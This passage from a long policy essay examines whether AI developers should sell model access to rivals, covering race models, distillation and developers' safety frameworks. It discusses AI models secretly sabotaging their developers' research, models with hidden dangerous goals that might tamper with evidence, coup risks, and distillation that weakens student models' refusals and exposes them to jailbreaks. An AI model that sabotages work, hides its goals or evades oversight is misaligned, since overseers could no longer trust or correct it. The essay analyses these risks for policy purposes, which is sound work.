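| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

The leader wins in every row, so all the danger comes from the leader cutting its own precautions. The rival's willingness to build something unsafe is enough to create this danger, even if the rival never builds it.

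These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. It assumes that only the first AI matters, so coming second is worth nothing in itself. It also assumes that no government can impose a minimum safety level, and that each increase in safety slows development by the same amount, although some safety work also makes an AI more useful to customers. The model doesn't measure leads in time, so it can't show whether a lead of eight months is closer to 0.3 or to 0.03. The percentages illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate the risk from any real company.

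The formula also depends only on the gap between the first and second teams. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and access raises the third to 0.7. The leader is still ahead by 0.1, so its safety level doesn't change. Chinese developers have trailed several US companies, so in this model their progress would matter little until one of them reached second place. That could change if the third team minded losing much more than the second did, but Armstrong and colleagues assume equal enmity between all teams.

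A newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), makes restraint look more achievable. In it, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, the leader eventually stops and waits, even though the follower is still racing, and both may hold back once they are level. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so the follower adds none while it is behind. However, both firms have the same top speed, so the model doesn't directly test what happens when API access speeds up the follower.

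### Whether distilled models lose the teacher's safeguards

Anthropic also claims that when a rival distills Claude, the safeguards against misuse "do not transfer" to the rival's model. Any separate programs that a provider uses to screen requests and answers can't transfer, because a rival doesn't get them by collecting the answers. Claude learned to refuse requests in training, and a rival's model could learn this from examples of refusals. But a rival that wants coding skills has little reason to collect those examples.

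Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested how distillation affects a student model that already refuses harmful requests. They distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same families, using harmless instructions, and measured how often the students complied with harmful requests afterwards. They formatted the training text either as a chat or as plain text. The table shows the test on which each student's compliance with harmful requests rose the most.

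| Student and test | Before | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text | Same data without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 51% | 19% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 18% | 31% | 18% | 32% |

The last column matters most for Anthropic's claim. Gemma's and Qwen's refusals weakened about as much when the models trained on the same data without a teacher, so further training can have this effect with or without distillation. Only Llama did much worse with a teacher. The chat format also made the students better at following ordinary instructions, so a rival trying to improve its model would probably choose it.

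Budathoki and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. Harmful compliance changed by less than three percentage points when only the teacher or only the student used the chat format, and the big increases for Gemma came only when both used it.

The experiment differs from unauthorised distillation because its students were very small and learned from the teacher's full set of word probabilities, which a rival normally can't get from a commercial model. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) is closer, because its students learned from the written answers of OpenAI's o1-mini. The training was meant to make the students safer, but they became easier to trick into giving harmful answers, even though such tricks had worked on o1-mini only 3.1%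 of the time. The study suggests that the students may have magnified the teacher's rare mistakes or forgotten some of their own earlier safety training. If students can lose safeguards even while learning from safe answers, a rival has little reason to expect its model to gain them from answers about programming.

Neither experiment tested a finished commercial model. A developer can add its own safety training after distillation, so whether its product has safeguards depends mostly on how much the developer cares about them. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the refusals anyway. In that case, distillation does harm mainly by making the published model more capable.

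Anthropic says its tests support that concern. It reports that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a provider couldn't solve the problem by withholding answers on dangerous topics. But Anthropic has published no figures from these tests.

### Arguments for wider access

If only one company can automate AI research, it could become far more powerful than anyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few executives or officials with sole access to such systems could use them to take over a country. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A four-month lead would then be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and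 ChatGPT. The leading company could also build secret loyalties into its models, and outsiders might lack the skill to find them. Companies of similar strength could check each other's systems.

This is a good argument for having several capable developers, but a weaker one for selling research help to all of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing some abilities widely, but AI research abilities more narrowly, with a company's employees and auditors. Ordinary API access also does little to narrow a gap between one company's unreleased models and everyone else's.

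Having more developers carries its own risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, with enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026). Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could reduce racing and invest more in safety. Whether that would justify concentrating power depends on whether one worries more about a rushed AI or about the power its owner would hold.

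Closing access could also make AI development more secretive. If rivals copy whatever a company sells, the company has a reason to keep its best models to itself. Apollo Research's summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors*, on its *All Governances Papers* page, warns that the most advanced systems may come to exist only inside companies, hidden from regulators and competitors. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this worry. Restraint is harder to sustain in the model when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

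Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. With two teams and the same settings as before, the average chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if everyone knows every team's capability. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and adjusting. AI companies release new models every few months and study each other's closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic.

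The secrecy argument still doesn't show that companies must sell their models to rivals, because selling a model doesn't remove the danger METR sees in internal use. A company could let independent evaluators examine an unreleased model and publish what they find. Rivals and governments would then learn about its progress without rivals getting training data, but the company would have to cooperate or be compelled by law.

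Researchers outside AI companies, including those who work on safety, also need strong models. The o1-mini experiment required training student models on a commercial model's answers, and OpenAI's terms leave it unclear whether academics may do that. If AI speeds up capability research inside companies while safety researchers outside them have to work without it, safety research will fall further behind.

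Providers could approve researchers individually, but fraudsters would try to pose as researchers. Anthropic says people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploit its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has tightened its checks on all three. Leaving approval to providers would also let them choose who may test their products, while an independent body would have less reason to turn away critics.

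Finally, a company can present its commercial interest as a concern for safety. Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to maintain a monopoly. The ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's policy papers to religious dogma and says the company won't consider contrary evidence. Even Just Security, which supports sanctions, points out that US developers can earn back the cost of training only if their models' abilities remain exclusive.

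Anthropic has a commercial interest in this question, but it can still be right. One way to judge its sincerity is by what it does when safety costs it money. It gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from ordinary customers, which suggests that it is sincere. But its contract bans careful competitors as well as careless ones, and it promised more computing capacity for Claude in SpaceX's Cursor two months after reports that xAI had trained on Claude's outputs.

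### OpenAI and Alibaba as customers

People who discuss the danger from rivals often treat three questions as one: whether access makes the rival faster, whether the rival is less careful than the provider, and whether it would have reached the same point without access. The answers for OpenAI differ from those for Alibaba.

Access to Claude probably sped up OpenAI's work only slightly, if at all, and OpenAI would almost certainly have reached GPT-5 without it. When Anthropic cut off that access, it did not accuse OpenAI of being less careful. OpenAI also compared its models with Claude on safety, which could have made its own models safer.

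However, OpenAI is close to the frontier, so even a small speed-up could matter. It could narrow the gap between first and second place in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and push the frontier further ahead of safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's. Even a cautious rival can therefore add to the danger if it makes the leader hurry.

Alibaba probably gained more, though nobody outside the company knows how much time Claude saved it. The evidence that it is less careful is indirect. Anthropic's figures cover Chinese developers as a group, or models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and a company that publishes few test results may still run many tests. Using fake accounts suggests Alibaba was willing to break a competitor's rules, but doesn't show how Alibaba supervises its own models.

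Alibaba would probably have reached the same abilities without Claude, only later. It has many chips, skilled researchers and other Chinese companies' models to learn from. If it reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability in 12 months with Claude's help, but would have needed 15 without it, everyone else has three fewer months to prepare. Those months matter a lot if software makers would use them to fix security flaws, as Firefox's did in April, and very little if nobody would use them.

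## What safety frameworks say about customers and competitors

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections it adds when a model has them. Several developers have set a capability threshold for AI research, which is the level of ability that requires stronger protections. If the developer sells access to the model, it matters whether reaching the threshold obliges the developer to limit what customers do, and whether the developer treats a faster competitor as a danger or as a reason to relax its own protections.

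Anthropic has published the most about both customers and competitors. Its framework does not clearly require a limit on customers' AI research, but the company imposed one in June 2026.

### Thieves and customers in Anthropic's 2025 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) separated security standards, which keep outsiders away from the model's weights, from deployment standards, which govern how customers and employees use the model, for example by blocking certain answers. The standards came in numbered levels, with ASL-3 meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers and ASL-4 meant to stop governments.

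| What the model can do | Security standard | Deployment standard | Written case about misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Not required |
| Do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 | None | Required |
| Dramatically speed up AI development | At least ASL-4 | None | Expected |

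Anthropic had to restrict its model's answers because customers could use them to make weapons. Its concern at the AI research thresholds was different. The change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the danger at the first research threshold generally came from "autonomous internal sabotage", meaning a model that secretly undermines its work inside Anthropic. Limits on customers would not reduce that danger.

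That explanation doesn't cover the second research threshold, at which Anthropic wanted to protect its weights from foreign governments. A government that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own AI research. A rival could buy some of the same help through an API account, and the 2025 policy had no rule about such purchases.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, included a commitment to protect models against distillation attacks. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024, explaining that models at the security level it covered were not yet capable enough to be dangerous, but that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. The company has not restored the commitment, and version 3.4 mentions distillation only in its change history.

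### The two tests for automated research

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. In mid-November, Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) found nothing on the company's policy page dated later than its August risk report.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider its models to have crossed the AI research threshold in either of two cases. The first is that they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The doubling is relative to both the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without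 much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect.

Doubling the speed of progress is harder than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. Twice the speed means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the other 27-fold gain, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Forethought's research note treats the same tripling of software progress as the danger point. Some people read Anthropic's original, looser wording as doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less. Anthropic (2026) corrected the wording in April.

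In July the company narrowed the test again. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI's help only kept progress level by offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, even a large one.

Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The judgment had been close for months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

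Anthropic has applied both tests to its own research. Suppose Claude doubled the pace of a rival's progress but sped up Anthropic's by only a quarter, because the rival had started with weaker tools. Nothing in Anthropic's explanation of its November decision suggests that it would have counted the rival's gain.

### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

Version 3.4 describes how Anthropic plans to respond to the threshold regardless of what its competitors do, and how it thinks every frontier developer should respond. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second response unilaterally.

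| Where the danger comes from | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Become better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them | Show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products |
| Thieves | Fund ambitious and unconventional security research | Show the same for anyone who steals the weights, probably with security able to resist leading states |
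| Employees | Log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats | Show that even malicious insiders with full access would gain little, with controls that bind the chief executive too |
| The model itself | Test its behaviour systematically and look at its internal workings | Show that it has no dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence |

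The plan for customers is much weaker than the recommendation. Finding flaws in the safeguards is useful, but Anthropic could find every flaw and still have no safeguard against a particular kind of use.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished that part of the plan on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways to trick its classifiers. It compared the system's findings with those of outside bug hunters between April and September. That part of the plan concerned classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison used those for biological weapons. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about how easily a rival could get AI research help that Anthropic wanted to block.

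Rival developers appear in the recommendation as possible thieves of model weights. Anthropic suggests that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as this kind of threat. The same reasoning would seem to apply to research help, though Anthropic doesn't make that connection in the policy. If an outside body had checked that a rival was careful, selling it a strong coding model would be less worrying.

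The policy also assigns one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts for consistency with it. This review could cover a large supply deal with a rival, such as the one for Claude in SpaceX's Cursor, but the policy includes no rule for deciding whether such a deal is too dangerous.

### Does faster research count as catastrophic harm?

Whether the recommendation covers a rival's research depends on what "catastrophic harm" means. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

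In a hypothetical case, a rival has Claude repair its training software for a year. The repairs themselves hurt nobody, but they let the rival release its next model four months early, and a stranger uses that model to make a biological weapon before anyone has prepared a defence.

On a narrow reading, the recommendation doesn't apply, because the rival used Anthropic's product to write software and a third person later caused the harm with a different company's model. The measures Anthropic suggests also fit this reading. Restrictions that resist trickery and strong protection for the weights are better suited to guarding against someone who asks for weapon designs than someone who asks why a training run has crashed.

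A broader reading relies on the words "more likely". In this example, using Claude helps a company with weak safeguards get a dangerous model sooner, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's reason for having the threshold supports this reading. Anthropic says that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly, which would presumably matter wherever the research took place.

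The broader reading seems closer to the policy's purpose, but it would still leave out a lot of research help. The recommendation concerns users who become *significantly* more likely to cause harm, and a rival with a good coding model of its own may save only a little time by using Claude.

Anthropic's risk assessments haven't settled the matter. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February lists monitoring what its models can do and checking them for dangerous goals as protections against automated research. It lists no limits on customers, although the company expected other frontier developers to use Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic listed the danger that Claude might sabotage those customers' research. Elsewhere in the report, it raised the opposite worry, that Claude might help them too much.

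### Promises that depend on competitors

Before 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. It dropped this promise because of what it calls a collective action problem: if one company stopped to improve its safety measures while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced, and the company that stopped would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

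In this argument, a fast, careless competitor is both a danger and a reason for Anthropic to promise less. The argument therefore gives Anthropic a reason to care about what it sells, because a company that pauses loses more of its lead if competitors can use its latest product to catch up.

In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic describes what it will do in three situations. Two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

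If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. For example, if Anthropic is nine months ahead and the safety work takes six months, it can finish while still in the lead. But if access to Claude lets a competitor catch up in four months, Anthropic will lose its lead before the work is done, and the promise will no longer apply.

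If every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and delay until it has done so. If OpenAI and Google both had excellent protections, but a third developer with none reached the threshold partly by using Claude, not all competitors would meet the condition, and Anthropic would no longer have to match the two careful ones.

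If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two promises are worth having, but they are easy to avoid because they depend on strong evidence about other companies' secrets. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. That question became urgent in November, when the company announced that the threshold had been met. However, the announcement was about expected progress and named no model, and the company was still "evaluating the implications".

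The policy also allows Anthropic to go ahead when risk across the industry is high, on the ground that its own models add little to the dangers that other companies' models would pose anyway. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic must compare its models and protections with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe how it warned the public and pressed for regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must then approve the report.

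These are real checks, but the comparison leaves out the danger that Claude adds by helping rivals build stronger models. Suppose other companies' models pose a 5% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's own models would add only half a percentage point. If one of those five points exists only because rivals used Claude, Anthropic's true contribution is 1.5 points. Anthropic defines the background danger as what other systems "unavoidably" pose, so strictly that figure shouldn't include danger Anthropic helped create. But the list of things Anthropic must report doesn't include how much Claude has helped its rivals.

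The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that companies will follow such rules to the letter. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if their model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed a threshold. He would prefer companies to follow their rules even when they think a case shouldn't count, because they set those rules in advance to resist excuses made under pressure.

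Some of Anthropic's later actions fit the more favourable half of that prediction. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Under version 3.4, Anthropic may pause in any circumstances, whether or not the appendix applies. Stopping general release keeps the newest models from rivals and everyone else, but it doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from using them for its own research.

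### The limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5

The clearest rule against customers using a model for AI research is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It describes new safeguards against helping customers develop frontier language models. The safeguards cover work such as building systems that prepare training data, writing software that spreads training over many chips, and designing AI chips. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of using Claude for similar infrastructure work.

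Anthropic cited a safety risk, "accelerating other AI developers" whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. It said its terms of service already banned such use, but that the ban was least likely to stop companies willing to break it.

At first Anthropic hid the safeguard from customers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original description. When Fable detected a forbidden request, it would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by changing the customer's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or using a slightly retrained version. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in a thousand. Its launch announcement listed the safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation,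 but not this one.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the plan "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, and Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". Within two days Anthropic had apologised and changed the plan. It now sends such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the customer. The company said it had "made the wrong trade-off" in a statement to Wired, quoted by Futurism.

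The technical case for secrecy was that people who try to get round a safeguard often send many versions of a request and keep whichever ones succeed. With a visible warning, they know immediately that a version has failed, whereas a slightly worse answer is hard to recognise. But honest customers can't recognise it either, which is also a drawback of secretly altering answers for suspected distillers. Here, the harm could be a bug in someone's research code.

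Making the safeguard visible didn't settle which research it should cover. Much safety research involves training models or studying their internal workings, often with the same software that companies use to build products. The essay's author asked friends who do this research whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell. One reader reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Because the reader knew about the switch, they could take the work elsewhere.

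The safeguard probably slows a determined rival only a little. A rival blocked from Fable still gets Opus 4.8, which did all the engineering without human help in Kirgis and colleagues' test of AI research agents. The rival therefore loses only the difference between the two models. It could also split its work into pieces that look like ordinary programming. Anthropic has not published figures on how often the classifier detects the work it is meant to catch.

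People also disagreed about the motive. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticises Anthropic for applying its safeguards unevenly and defining safety narrowly. Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect told Wired that the company seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* argues that a company may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, whether it fears careless competitors or competition in general. That is right about a company's freedom to choose its customers, but the motive matters when the company presents the refusal as a safety measure. Anthropic's refusal, like the ban in its contract, covers careful rivals as well as careless ones.

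The programmer Simon Willison proposed reversing the rule, so that the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Willison reasons that this would stop the frontier from advancing. It probably wouldn't, because the second-placed company could use the best model to overtake the first, and the ban would then apply to the new leader. But the proposal does highlight an awkward aspect of the safeguard, since Anthropic treats research as dangerous when customers do it but uses the same model for its own.

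Anthropic's framework did not require the safeguard when the company introduced it, because the underlying model was, by the company's own account, still well below its human engineers at AI research. Version 3.4 of the framework, published a month later, still includes no limit on customers' research in its plan for models above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore remove the safeguard without changing its policy. However, the policy requires the company to follow any protection it describes in a risk report, or to report departures from it, so describing the safeguard in one would make it somewhat harder to remove quietly.

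Developers can protect a model more completely by keeping it in-house. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an unreleased system, "Model 2", that scored 62.8% on a test of models' ability to replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only internally. Thezvi guesses at several possible reasons, including a worry about speeding up others.

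### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a category for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps each of them about as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a research agent better than any human scientist, or new generations of models produced in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

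At the High capability level, OpenAI requires strong security for the model. For biology and cybersecurity, but not for self-improvement, it also requires safeguards against misuse before customers get access. Anthropic's 2025 policy is similar, because its research threshold requires protection against theft but not against misuse by paying customers. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate protections, which would affect customers only because there would be no new model to sell.

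The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a type of capability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities of that type and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

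The last condition is easy to meet if a rival publishes its weights, because users can then strip out any safeguards and almost anything OpenAI did would be more protective. The rival may also have used OpenAI's models to build its own. Suppose a company distils OpenAI's answers on cybersecurity and releases an unprotected model that is nearly as good at hacking. OpenAI could then argue that blocking its own customers' hacking requests achieves less, since attackers have an alternative. The argument might be correct, but OpenAI's failure to stop one customer would then have weakened its protections against all the others.

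The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost. The company recommends stronger security for the second level. It also reviews a written safety case before a public launch and, for these two levels, before large-scale use inside Google. Google could consider rivals among its customers in that safety case, but the levels are defined by effects on AI progress and on Google's teams, and the framework sets no specific limit on customers' AI research.

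In an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, the first research level covered models that could greatly speed up AI research either at a leading laboratory or in other research groups. On paper, a model could therefore have reached that level by speeding up outsiders' research.

Google DeepMind recommends some protections to the whole industry because they achieve little if only one company adopts them, and it says its own adoption may depend on what others do. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't set out a procedure for deciding when a competitor's conduct justifies doing less, which gives it more discretion and makes it harder for outsiders to hold it accountable.

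### Four other developers

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also published frameworks in 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer and version | Threshold for AI research | Limit on customers' AI research | How rivals' models affect protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | None. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | None | Meta asks whether its model would uniquely make a catastrophe possible, so what others have released matters |
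| xAI, August 2025 | None. It covers malicious use and loss of control | None | No procedure like OpenAI's |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Part of a wider category for models that do expert work alone | None specifically | Microsoft considers what its model adds to tools already available |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Fully automated research, development and deployment of frontier models | None specifically, though Amazon promises safeguards before release | No procedure like OpenAI's |

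Meta's test matters most for competitors. If another company has already released an equally capable model, Meta's model no longer makes the catastrophe uniquely possible, and the case for restricting it weakens. Microsoft's comparison could have a similar effect. Neither company has to declare that it is lowering its standards, because the comparison is part of the original assessment. A rival that publishes a strong model, perhaps one trained on the outputs of another company's model, can therefore lead several developers to protect their models less without breaking any rules.

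### California's law and the European code

Neither of the main legal texts clearly requires a developer to assess how much its sales speed up a rival. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model helping with weapons, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Speeding up a rival's development is not such an incident, but if the rival's model later caused one, one could argue that the developer had contributed to the harm. Anthropic says its policy doesn't adopt any law's definition and that it deals with SB 53 in separate documents.

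The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. A company that follows the code should therefore ask whether its model can do AI research. A thorough company might also ask whom the model could do that research for, though the code doesn't tell it to.

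### Should frameworks cover rival customers?

A developer could defend leaving customers out of its safety framework by arguing that its own staff can use stronger, unreleased models, so watching internal research probably reduces more risk than questioning customers. Help with AI research is also hard to tell apart from help with ordinary programming, and the Fable episode showed how quickly a rule against such help can worry safety researchers. And if companies could use their safety policies to block competitors, people would have more reason to suspect that the rest of those policies served the companies' interests too.

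This is a good argument against a general ban on helping rivals with research, but a much weaker one for ignoring the question. Anthropic and OpenAI both guard their weights more closely once a model becomes good at AI research, which makes little sense unless it matters who gets that ability. API access gives a rival less of that ability than stolen weights would, but a developer can measure what it sells far more easily than what a thief takes. The frameworks also let developers lower their protections when competitors catch up, or make their promises depend on competitors' progress. A company that considers a rival's progress when deciding how far to lower its own protections can't reasonably ignore it when deciding what to sell to that rival.

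A developer could address much of this without blocking anyone. When it publishes a risk assessment, it could estimate how much AI research its known competitors did with its models, say which of them have published safety tests, and explain whether their gains affected its decision to go ahead. Anthropic already has to compare its protections with competitors' when it relies on marginal risk, and it could estimate the rest from its logs. It would have to keep the published result fairly general, because details could help other developers move faster. That was its reason for the redactions in METR's October assessment.
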